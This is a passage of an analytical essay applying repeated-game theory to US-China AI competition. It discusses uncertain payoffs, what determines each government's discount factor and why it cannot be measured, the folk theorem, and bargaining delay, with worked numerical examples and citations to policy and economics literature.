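T depends mostly on what a government expects to gain by getting ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

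James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that getting to AGI first brings no sudden leap in military power, because a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade, whatever drones the attacker has. The defender could cut its launch systems off from outside networks, and if missile defence became perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities beforehand. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and might fail.

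The payoff from cheating also depends on how long the lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a model of the same type four months later. Suppose that a period in the base example is one year, and that a cheater's payoff accrues at a yearly rate of 5 while it leads and 1 after its rival catches up. With a four-month lead, T is 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2.33, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. T exceeds 3 only if the lead lasts more than six months.

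Few people would claim to know whether the next AI lead will last five months or seven. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because building the aircraft takes factories and know-how that rivals can't copy from a paper. They also concede that self-improving AI might widen a lead, though they expect diminishing returns.

### What a disaster would cost

The other big unknown is the harm from a system that escapes control. Some people who write about AI safety treat racing alone as a gamble. With probability p the AI escapes and causes a loss of D, and otherwise the racer wins W. If neither side builds, each gets 0. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint only if

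(1 − p)W > pD, or p < W / (W + D)

Roussel and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on expert surveys. If disaster is four times as bad as victory is good, the break-even risk is 20%, so the payoff from racing while the rival holds back (T) exceeds the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If disaster is six times as bad, the break-even risk is 14%, T is below R, and a government that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. The 15% estimate is also shaky. They cite a survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave disasters of that magnitude at least a 10% chance.

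Governments will not learn these payoffs from experience in time. Fearon points out that forecasters of war usually have no real test data, so they build simulations on many assumptions and can't easily tell whether the results are any good. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, hopes that a faster and more open race would end the dangerous period in which nobody knows what the other side has. Governments would in effect learn their payoffs by racing. Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. If he is right, a government might learn how bad mutual racing is only after being harmed by it.

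A payoff in the model is also what a government expects to get, which may differ from what it would actually get. Karl Mueller similarly argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, regardless of what it can really do. If Chinese leaders think a lead would be decisive, China's T is high even if Fearon is right.

### Why neither government will say

Even if two governments were only ignorant of each other's payoffs, asking might not help, as Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains. In its example, two states dispute $100, and each could go to war with an even chance of taking it all, at a cost of $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each between $31 and $69. If instead each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split satisfies both.

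Fearon adds that rational leaders would realise that the other side knows things they don't, and that both could gain by sharing what they know. Lack of information therefore cannot fully explain a war. There must also be a reason the two sides don't share what they know, and Fearon argues that each can gain by misrepresenting its strength or resolve.

A government bargaining over AI has several reasons to misrepresent its payoffs. If it privately prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, it can still pretend to be eager to race and demand a concession, such as looser chip controls, in return for holding back. If instead its T is 9 and its δ is 0.6, it would cheat on any deal, and it gains by passing itself off as a government with a T of 5. A rival that believes this will hold back for one period, during which the government can race and receive 9. A government that is behind can exaggerate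 the danger of AI in the hope that the leader slows down. Chinese and American officials therefore have trouble telling whether the other side's warnings about superintelligence are sincere or tactical.

Some of the uncertainty would remain even if both governments were completely honest and shared their secrets. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that perfectly rational people with the same information reach the same probabilities, but he grants that real analysts often don't, because the world is too complex for them. Much of the disagreement about AI disasters looks like this, since researchers who have read the same papers give very different odds.

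Erik Gartzke replied to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* that if uncertainty causes wars, then explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A scholar filling in a payoff table faces the same difficulty. Washington can learn whatever the scholar learns about China's payoffs from public sources and allow for it in its policy, so the beliefs most likely to wreck a deal are the ones that neither of them can observe.

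### One rivalry, several games

With so much hidden, analysts have to supply the payoffs themselves, and they have arrived at different games for the same two countries.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, assigns a payoff of A to the country that develops AGI first and B to the other. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − x, where x is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a coordination game if it is smaller. In the coordination game, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria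 even in a single round.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. A danger cost of 1 then produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 a coordination game. If the two countries faced this table in every period, as in the base example, the critical discount factor would be

1 − c / [(0.5 − x)(A − B)]

which is 0.5 for a cost of 1 and 0.25 for a cost of 1.5. (Abraham and colleagues' own repeated version works differently, because the arrival of AGI ends the game.) They assume that both governments have the same information and see the same benefits and risks, and they list this among the model's limitations.

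In the model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, each country can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root finds that risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible. The value of sabotage is disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by an analyst who has worked on the question with RAND colleagues, criticises a proposal that the United States and China deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, arguing that the threat is not credible. If sabotage would do little damage, the country carrying it out would also gain less from it.

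Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would be decisive but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, that the developer might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat armies, and that whoever did control it could overthrow democracy at home. Both countries should therefore prefer that nobody builds it. The payoffs they assign are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 (the printed table swaps T and S, contradicting the text). They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it believes the other will.

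Fearon also gives reasons for a low T, but he thinks a lead is worth little militarily, whereas Katzke and Futerman think it would be worth so much that rivals might go to war over it. A treaty against chasing a lead is therefore urgent if the lead would be decisive, but hardly needed if it would be small.

A change in one belief can also undo the trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman's example shows. In it, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance no better than extinction, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5%, it would hold back.

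The moratorium model from Roussel and colleagues can produce four different games, depending chiefly on C, the cost of losing control measured against a safe win worth 1. When two equally capable rivals compete for a winner-takes-all prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable in the model once C exceeds about 1.6. Pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does once C exceeds about 8.9. Raising the model's measure of technological uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that second threshold to about 2.2. A government with a C of 3 would therefore need reassurance about its rival before pausing at the lower level of uncertainty, but would pause unconditionally at the higher level.

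Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, see the situation as a stag hunt, another name for this kind of coordination game. Hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. They argue that one country's use of an AI model does not use it up, so countries can gain more from developing AI jointly and avoiding mistakes than from going it alone. They give no numbers for these gains. Their argument suits chatbots better than weapons, because only one side at a time can have a military lead.

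| Analysis | Game | Payoff assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma, or coordination game if the danger is large | How the gain from accelerating alone compares with the shared cost of danger |
| Root | Prisoner's dilemma with mutual sabotage | Sabotaging the rival pays whatever the rival does |
| Katzke and Futerman | Trust dilemma | War, loss of control and tyranny at home push T far below R |
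| Roussel and colleagues | Four games, from a forced race to an unconditional pause | How bad losing control is compared with a safe win |
| The win-or-disaster gamble | Prisoner's dilemma at low risk, stag hunt at high risk | How many times worse disaster is than victory is good |
| Babic and Wong | Stag hunt | Countries can share the benefits of AI, so joint gains are the largest |

### How far the threshold moves

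Putting beliefs like these into the base example one at a time shows how much depends on them.

| What both governments believe | T | R | P | S | Lowest δ for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A lead is worth more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Mutual racing is not so bad | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The rival's AI would cause a disaster | 5 | 3 | −3 | −4 | 0.25 |
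| Anyone's AI would cause a disaster | 1 | 3 | −3 | −4 | any |
| A lead lasts four months | 2.33 | 3 | 1 | 0 | any |

The two disaster rows subtract a shared loss of 4 from different cells. If each government trusts its own laboratories and fears only the other's, it loses 4 whenever the rival races. T stays at 5, but the punishment for cheating is much harsher, so the threshold halves. If a government also fears its own laboratories, it loses 4 when it races alone too, so T falls to 1. Because T is then below R, restraint is an equilibrium even between governments that place no value on future payoffs. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, because a government whose rival races gets −3 by racing and −4 by showing restraint.

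Near the base example, the threshold is more sensitive to R than to T. Raising R from 3 to 4 lowers it to 0.25, whereas lowering T from 5 to 4 lowers it only to 0.33. Yet people arguing about AI races concentrate on T and on the disaster, and say much less about how good mutual restraint would be, for instance whether both countries could still use narrower AI to develop medicines.

The formula does not include S, the payoff from holding back while the rival races. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which is a claim about S. A worse S does not increase the temptation to cheat on a rival who is holding back, but it does make a government more afraid to hold back when it is unsure whether the rival will.

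### Reading payoffs from words and money

Officials sometimes come close to stating a payoff. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put AI into a range of military systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Because he backed this opinion with an order, it is better evidence of his preferences than a speech aimed at Beijing. But it covers only military systems under one secretary, and it doesn't show what he would prefer if China were visibly holding back.

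Roussel and colleagues count government actions, along with polls and open letters, as evidence of what states fear. Their examples include President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that year. Trump revoked the order, so it was evidence of one administration's beliefs at most. Signing the declaration required very little of the signatories, and a government with no intention of holding back could have signed it just as easily.

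A government's action reveals more about its payoffs if a government with different payoffs would lose too much by copying it. Letting foreign inspectors into the largest data centres would be such an action, because a government that planned to cheat would expect to be caught. Neither country has offered to do this.

The two countries' spending on AI is large enough to be a serious signal, but it does not show that either prefers racing to mutual restraint. A government that expects its rival to race will race too as long as mutual racing (P) is better than restraint alone (S), which is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Heavy spending therefore reveals only the order of the two worst payoffs. To learn whether racing against a restrained rival (T) is better than mutual restraint (R), an observer would have to watch a government choose while its rival was plainly holding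 back, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet been in that position with AI. The critical discount factor depends on this comparison between T and R.

Each side also treats the other's spending as a sign of aggressive intent and spends more in response, as Arbel and Tokson describe, so the spending partly creates the hostility that people infer from it. Much of the American money comes from companies pursuing profits, which are not the government's payoffs.

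### Ranges and rankings

An adviser who can't name the payoffs might still be able to bound them. If R is 3, T is between 4 and 9, and P is between −3 and 1, the threshold lies between 0.14 and 0.75. Governments with a δ of 0.8 can then sustain restraint whatever the exact payoffs are. With the effective discount factor of 0.69 from the earlier case of accidents and changes of leader, they can do so only if the true payoffs put the threshold no higher than 0.69. The bounds are also guesses. If T could be as high as 20, the threshold could reach 0.89, and a δ of 0.8 would no longer be enough across the whole range.

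Rearranging the condition for restraint gives the adviser an easier question:

T − R ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (R − P)

At a δ of 0.8, the fraction in brackets is 4. Restraint is possible unless the advantage of racing alone over mutual restraint is more than four times the advantage of mutual restraint over mutual racing. Someone who thinks leads disappear within months and someone who expects a lead to bring dominance can both judge whether this condition holds without assigning any payoffs. They will reach opposite answers, but they will be disagreeing about a single comparison.

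Some conclusions require only a ranking of the payoffs. If both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, the size of that preference doesn't matter, because restraint is then an equilibrium at any discount factor δ and neither has to threaten the other. If only China prefers racing alone, the threat of punishment has to deter only China, so only China's δ has to clear the threshold.

Published analyses disagree about how to rank the payoffs. Some model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where T is above R, and others as a trust dilemma, where T is below R. Even when analyses agree on the ranking, the size of the payoffs affects the practical advice. Let h be the probability that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10h and racing is worth 2h + (1 − h), so a government should hold back if h is at least one in nine. If R were 3 instead of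 10, the ranking would be the same, but h would have to be at least one in two. Katzke and Futerman rely on the large payoff gap when they argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. With an R of 3, inspectors would have to give each government much more confidence that its rival was holding back.

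## What the discount rate stands for and why it cannot be measured

The payoffs determine only the threshold, and restraint also requires each government's δ to reach it. Patience is only one component of δ, but people loosely use the word for the whole number, which can make δ seem easier to determine than the threshold.

### What goes into δ

Let r be a government's yearly rate of time preference, meaning how fast a payoff loses weight simply because it comes later. Let L be the response lag in years, which sets the length of a period. Let h be the yearly chance that the rivalry stops mattering, perhaps because one country's AI settles the contest for good. Then

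δ = e^(−rL) × (1 − h)^L

If r is 5% and h is zero, δ is 0.951 for a one-year period and 0.779 for a five-year period. A 20% yearly chance of a decisive change lowers the one-year figure to about 0.76 (0.951 × 0.8) and the five-year figure to about 0.26, which is far below the threshold of 0.5 in the base example.

Time preference does surprisingly little of the work. With a one-year lag and no decisive change in prospect, r would have to reach 69% to bring δ down to 0.5. A low δ is more likely to come from slow detection or from a belief that the contest will soon be over. Governments that differ in all of these respects can end up with the same δ:

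| Government | r | L | h | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a decisive change soon | 5% | 1 year | 20% | 0.76 |
| Cares little about later years | 27% | 1 year | 0 | 0.76 |
| Would be slow to detect cheating | 5% | 5.5 years | 0 | 0.76 |

The model treats these governments alike, but an adviser would distinguish between them. Inspectors might shorten a lag from five and a half years to one year, and new evidence might change a government's mind about how soon AI will be decisive, but nobody has a method for making a government care more about the 2030s.

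### Why conduct does not reveal δ

If the two countries held back for ten years, an analyst could conclude that each government's δ was at least (T − R) / (T − P). This bound holds whatever strategies they were using, because a government can always get P by racing, so no punishment is harsher than permanent mutual racing. But the bound depends on payoffs that nobody knows. With the ranges from the end of the previous section, it could be from 0.14 to 0.75. If mutual restraint was better than racing alone, there is no bound.

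Racing is even less informative about δ. Mutual racing is an equilibrium at every δ, so two governments with a δ of 0.99 can both keep racing because each expects the other to race. The present behaviour of Washington and Beijing is therefore consistent with any degree of patience on either side.

If a government broke a working arrangement, the breach would not by itself show that its δ was too low. The government might have cheated because it thought the rival was about to, or the breach might not have been its decision.

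Choices are a poor guide to a player's discount rate, even in a laboratory. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew was following grim trigger. This removed any doubt about the opponent's strategy and any reason to be kind to it. Only 1–3% of the subjects behaved exactly as the theory predicts, and 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Anyone who inferred discount factors from these choices by assuming optimal play would have been wrong about nearly all of the subjects.

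### The same problem in econometrics

Economists who study more routine decisions have proved a general version of this. In 1987 John Rust modelled how the head of bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. A manager who replaces engines early might be giving a lot of weight to future breakdowns, or might find old engines expensive to run now. Rust showed in 1994 that records of choices cannot separate the two explanations without further assumptions, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much the records leave undetermined.

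Their argument carries over to a government that sometimes races and sometimes holds back, depending on circumstances. With a common assumption about the random influences on each choice, the logarithm of the odds that it races is

log odds = U + δF

F is how much racing now changes the value of the government's choices next period, and an analyst can calculate it from the recorded choices. U is the rest, mostly the gain from racing today. Suppose the government races 60% of the time in some circumstance, which makes the log odds 0.4, and suppose F is −2. Then δ = 0.8 with U = 2 fits the record perfectly, and so does δ = 0 with U = 0.4. The government is strongly tempted to race but worries about the future in the first case, while in the second it is barely tempted and ignores the future.

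Magnac and Thesmar prove that for any discount factor, some set of payoffs will fit the data exactly. They credit Charles Manski with the most extreme case, in which a model with a discount factor of zero can reproduce any forward-looking behaviour. More records of the same kind do not help identify the discount factor, because each new circumstance comes with its own unknown payoff U.

The way out is to find two circumstances that have the same U and a different F. Suppose that in the second one F is −0.5 and the government races 83% of the time, so the log odds are 1.6. Subtracting one equation from the other removes U:

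1.6 − 0.4 = δ × (−0.5 + 2)

so δ is 0.8. Econometricians call the assumption that U is the same an exclusion restriction.

In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) object that U also contains some later payoffs, which makes it hard to know when two circumstances share it. They assume only that today's payoffs are the same, which is easier to defend. One study of textbook buyers, for instance, assumed that the expected resale price affected what a book would be worth to a student later but not now. Under this weaker assumption, the calculation yields a finite list of possible discount factors, not always a single one. Most applied researchers pick a plausible value, such as 0.95, instead of estimating the discount factor.

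Another approach is to make assumptions about the payoffs. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) assume a specific formula for the payoffs and obtain a single discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) relies on the general shape of the payoffs instead, and extends the method to games whose players lack full information about one another.

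For the United States and China, an exclusion restriction would require an event that both governments could foresee and that changed the later years of the rivalry without affecting this year's payoffs. An agreement in 2027 that foreign inspectors would start work in 2029 is about the best candidate. A government that cared about 2029 would have more to lose by racing in 2027, and the change in its behaviour would show how much it cared. Unlike a bus engine, the rival would read the same agreement and might change its behaviour at once, which would alter this year's payoffs. There would also be only one such event, whereas Rust had thousands of monthly observations.

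The previous section's disagreements affect what an analyst can assume about the payoffs. An analyst could reasonably assume that a longer lead is worth at least as much as a shorter one. To get a single δ, the analyst would probably also have to assume that each extra month of lead is worth the same, which people who expect a winner-take-all outcome would reject.

Magnac and Thesmar also assume that decision-makers' beliefs about what follows from each choice match what really happens. A maintenance manager has seen many engines fail, but no government has seen a decisive breakthrough in AI. A government that wrongly expected one next year would look impatient to an analyst who assumed its beliefs were correct.

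### Asking people about the future

Psychologists and economists often measure patience directly, by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. *Measuring Time Preferences*, by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, explains that even these choices partly reflect things other than time preference. For example, someone who is short of cash may take the money now, however patient they are.

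In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues came closer to world politics by running experiments with people who play key roles in negotiating and ratifying treaties. They examined how patience and strategic reasoning shape the kind of treaty these people prefer. The experiments measure the patience of individual officials. Turning those measurements into a discount factor for a state would require a rule for combining the officials' preferences, which runs into the difficulties with treating a state as a single player.

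A single number δ may also be the wrong way to describe how people discount. In experiments, many people discount more steeply between the present and the next period than between later periods. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, added this "present bias" to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found cooperation harder to sustain than Axelrod suggested. They took the pattern from behavioral research and did not estimate it for any government.

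The effect is easy to calculate. Let b, a number between 0 and 1, multiply every payoff that is not immediate, so that the next period counts bδ, the one after it bδ², and so on. Grim trigger then sustains restraint if

bδ / (1 − δ) ≥ (T − R) / (R − P)

The right-hand side is 1 in the base example, so the threshold for δ is 1 / (1 + b). It rises from 0.5 with no bias (b = 1) to 0.625 when b is 0.6.

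Present bias weakens tit for tat much more. Under that rule a government can cheat once, gain 2, hold back for one period while the rival punishes it, and then return to mutual restraint. It loses only 3 during the punishment, getting 0 instead of 3, so the rule deters cheating only if bδ is at least 2/3. With b at 0.6, no δ below 1 is high enough. *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* reports a similar pattern in theory and simulations, where present bias undermines forgiving strategies but has no significant effect on grim trigger. This is a problem for AI restraint because two governments that expect accidents would want a forgiving rule.

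Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport, in *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012), doubt that a steady rate of discounting describes how leaders think about the future. They draw on a psychological theory that people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. On this view, a leader in 2026 might agree to limits for 2030 because the goal is attractive, then balk in 2029 when the practical drawbacks become clear. Krebs and Rapport propose this mechanism but do not estimate any country's δ. Dvir (2021), a dissertation that combines experiments with a statistical study of leaders, finds that how far ahead people look depends on their situation as well as their disposition, so even one leader's horizon may not be fixed.

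### What historians of great powers measured

David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studies how leaders' time horizons affect their response to rising powers. In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein (2017) looks at how established powers dealt with Germany in the late nineteenth century, the United States around 1900, Germany between the world wars and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. He finds more cooperation than theories of rivalry would predict. Leaders tend to put off dealing with a distant threat and benefit from cooperation in the meantime, a choice they sometimes regret.

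Patience favours restraint in the repeated game, but in Edelstein's cases a declining power that cares more about the future has more reason to confront its rival early, before the rival grows strong. The effects differ because power shifts over time in his cases, while every period of the base example is the same. A finding that Washington had a long time horizon would therefore not show that restraint was more likely.

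Edelstein infers horizons from the historical record. In his review for the Modern War Institute, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Albert Wolf complains that the book does not explain how to measure them. He mentions stand-ins that other researchers have used, such as the length of a leader's term or whether two states share a border. The length of a term has more to do with whether the leader will still be in office, and a shared border has more to do with whether the two states will still have to deal with each other. Beliefs about the future of the relationship do belong in δ, but neither stand-in measures patience.

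### The long game and the next election

The best-known anecdote about China's patience is doubtful. People cite it to support the common claim that China plans for the long term while elected governments cannot look past the next election. In 1972 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, supposedly told Richard Nixon that it was too early to judge the French Revolution. Nixon's interpreter, Chas Freeman, said decades later that Zhou had been talking about the unrest in France in 1968.

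Better evidence comes from Chinese policy after the Cold War. Edelstein wrote in War on the Rocks that Washington concentrated on short-term threats while Beijing was patiently "biding its time", and that this allowed them to cooperate. But a weak country that expects to become stronger has good reason to wait even if it cares little about the distant future, because acting now would fail. Waiting demonstrates patience only if the country gave up something worth having. Kori Schake observed in Cato Unbound's *How International Hegemony Changes Hands* (2018) that China's leaders had talked of biding their time a decade earlier and now seemed to think it would soon be time to challenge the American-led order. A change in their estimate of American strength seems a more likely explanation than a change in their patience.

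Even real patience would not imply restraint, because a patient government could be willing to spend twenty years racing to become the leading power in AI.

The White House budget office sets discount rates for agencies to use when weighing the later effects of a regulation. It used 3% and 7% from 2003, switched to 2% under Biden in 2023 and returned to the old figures under Trump in 2025. These rates apply to regulations, not to a president's dealings with China, but they give a sense of scale. With a one-year lag and no decisive change in prospect, 2% gives a δ of 0.98 and 7% gives 0.93. Both are well above 0.75, the threshold when racing alone is worth 9.

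Elections matter more because they change leaders than because voters are generally short-sighted. In an interview in Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein said that Trump had a very short time horizon, but that the United States would have had a fairly short one under any president because it saw threats approaching from China and Russia. He also said he did not know whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to its leader.

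### Beliefs about AI timelines

Two equally patient governments can have very different discount factors if they disagree about how soon AI will settle the contest. Suppose that both have an r of 5%:

| Yearly chance of a decisive change | Average wait | δ, one-year lag | δ, two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 10 years | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 5 years | 0.76 | 0.58 |
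| 40% | 2.5 years | 0.57 | 0.33 |

An outsider who knew that a government's δ was 0.57 but overlooked its beliefs about AI would conclude that it discounted the future at 56% a year. One government with short timelines is enough to rule out restraint. In the base example with a two-year lag, a government in the bottom row would cheat even if its rival were confident that nothing decisive would happen for decades.

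This may explain part of China's reputation for patience. Beijing's main AI strategy does not mention artificial general intelligence, while American officials talk about who will win. If that contrast reflects what each government believes, Beijing expects artificial general intelligence later than Washington does, and would have the higher δ even if Xi and Trump cared equally about 2040.

Disagreements about timelines are at least about facts, so evidence can change them. But a warning about AI could make restraint either easier or harder to sustain. If an American scientist persuades Chinese officials that superintelligence could escape control, racing looks worse to them and the δ needed for restraint falls. If the scientist also persuades them that superintelligence is three years away, their own δ falls too.

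Believing that a decisive change is imminent has exactly the same effect as impatience only if what happens after the change does not depend on who raced before it. If the country in the lead at that moment wins everything, short timelines also increase the gain from cheating. If racing itself causes a disaster, short timelines can be a reason to hold back.

### Changes without levels

An analyst can still tell whether a policy raises or lowers δ without knowing its initial value. If satellite images and inspections cut the response lag from a year to three months, δ rises for any government that discounts the future. It rises from 0.95 to 0.99 for the patient government that expects no decisive change, and from 0.57 to 0.87 for the one that expects such a change within a few years.

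The reply also holds if inspections have some side effects, such as spreading technical knowledge that brings a decisive change closer. Cutting the lag to a quarter of its length still raises δ unless the combined yearly rate of discounting, from time preference and the chance of a decisive change, more than quadruples. If that chance started at 20% a year, it would have to rise to about 59% before inspections lowered δ, even for a government with no time preference. The chance could rise further for a government that did discount later years. The analyst therefore needs a rough idea of how much knowledge inspectors might spread, but doesn't need to know how patient either government is.

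This reasoning breaks down when the policy also changes the payoffs. If foreign inspectors learned how to copy an AI model, racing alone would become more tempting, and the threshold might rise by more than δ did. The reasoning also assumes that a higher δ never makes cooperation harder, which is true in the base example. But *Repeated games with present biased preferences* (Chade et al., 2008) shows that with present bias, a higher discount factor can shrink the set of outcomes that players can sustain, unless the worst that one player can impose on another is itself an equilibrium of a single round. Mutual racing meets that condition in the prisoner's dilemma, but a model in which the two countries can sabotage each other might not. Patience can also make governments bargain harder over the terms of a deal.

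An analyst may know that inspections would raise the discount factor without knowing whether the increase matters. If the threshold for restraint is 0.75, an increase from 0.57 to 0.87 makes restraint possible, while an increase from 0.95 to 0.99 makes no difference because restraint was already possible. Inspections could therefore be indispensable or superfluous, depending on a starting level that nobody can measure. An adviser can still recommend them if they require few concessions, but if Washington had to loosen chip controls to get them, it would want to know whether they were necessary.

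## Why the theory allows many outcomes and does not pick one

Suppose an adviser knew that both governments have a discount factor of 0.9 and face the payoffs of the base example. Restraint requires a discount factor of only 0.5, so the two countries could sustain it. The adviser still couldn't predict that they would, because permanent racing is also an equilibrium at 0.9, as are many arrangements between restraint and racing.

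### The folk theorem

Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew a general form of it before anyone published it. James Friedman published a version in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a stronger one in 1986. The theorem is that if players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium. The game must be able to produce the combination, and each player must get more than the worst its rival could force on it.

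The average payoff of a government that receives u₀ now, u₁ next period and so on is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Multiplying by (1 − δ) brings the total back to the scale of a single period, so a government that gets 3 every period has an average of 3. Let F be the set of all pairs of averages that the two countries could reach by mixing the four cells of the table over time. A government can always get at least P by racing. The theorem is then:

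For every pair (x, y) in F with x and y both greater than P, there is a δ* below 1 such that, for every δ above δ*, some equilibrium gives the United States x and China y.

In the base example, each country's average payoff could be anything from just above 1 to just below 4.33, the most one country can get while the other still gets 1.

Friedman's proof uses the grim-trigger threat of returning to the one-round equilibrium after any breach. Fudenberg and Maskin also allow harsher punishments, but the prisoner's dilemma has none, so the two theorems cover the same outcomes. If the two countries could also sabotage each other's data centres, harsher punishments might exist and the range of outcomes could be wider.

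### Five arrangements at a discount factor of 0.9

An arrangement is an equilibrium if neither government would gain by cheating at any point. Suppose any breach sets off permanent racing. A government that cheats while its rival is holding back gets 5 now and 1 ever after, which averages 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4. A government that cheats when it is supposed to hold back while its rival races gets 1 now instead of 0, and 1 ever after, which averages 1. Every arrangement in this table is an equilibrium because complying always gives each government at least as much as cheating would.

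| Arrangement | US average | China's average | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always hold back | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both hold back in every other period and race in between | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0.71 |
| China always holds back, the US races in every other period | 4.05 | 1.42 | 0.84 |
| The US always holds back, China races in every other period | 1.42 | 4.05 | 0.84 |
| Both always race | 1 | 1 | any |

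Full restraint could mean parity, with both countries agreeing to the same cap on the size of the models they train. Restraint in every other period could mean joint pauses for safety testing, with free development between them.

If China always held back and the United States did so only half the time, the deal would resemble a cap that preserves the American lead. American laboratories could release a new generation of models while Chinese laboratories agreed to stay behind. China's payoffs would alternate between 0 and 3, starting with 0. It would do much worse than under parity, but it would still comply, because cheating would lead to permanent racing and an average payoff of at most 1.4. If the roles were reversed, the United States would hold back while China caught up.

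Governments have signed unequal agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five tons each allowed to Britain and the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

The theorem excludes some outcomes. For example, the United States could not race forever while China held back forever, because China would average 0 and could get 1 by racing. But as the last column of the table shows, greater patience adds equilibria and removes none. At a δ of 0.6, full restraint and permanent racing are the only equilibria in the table. At 0.75 the joint pauses become sustainable, and at 0.85 both lopsided deals do. Greater patience therefore makes restraint possible, but it also makes it harder to predict what kind of restraint, if any, will follow.

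### Why a deal that is easier to keep can be harder to reach

When more deals are sustainable, the two governments also have more to argue about. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models states that must agree on one of several deals before they can enforce it. The bargaining is a war of attrition in which each side holds out for the deal it prefers, though both are worse off without a deal, until one accepts the other's terms. The two then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger.

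Suppose the base example allows only two deals. In one, the United States races alone in a quarter of the periods and both countries hold back in the rest. That deal is worth about 3.5 a year to the United States and 2.25 to China. The other deal swaps the roles. Until one country accepts the deal the other prefers, both race and each get 1 a year.

Waiting another year costs a government 1.25, since it could have had 2.25 by conceding. If the rival gives in, the government gains 1.25 a year for good. That is worth 1.25 / r today, where r is the government's whole yearly rate of discounting, including the chance that the rivalry ends. Let k be the yearly rate at which the rival gives in. In an equilibrium with real delay, each government must be exactly willing to wait, so

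k × 1.25 / r = 1.25

and k = r. Since either side may concede, an agreement arrives at a rate of 2r, and the average wait is 1 / (2r) years.

| Yearly rate of discounting | δ with a one-year lag | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 10 years |
| 10% | 0.90 | 5 years |
| 20% | 0.82 | 2.5 years |
| 40% | 0.67 | neither deal would hold |

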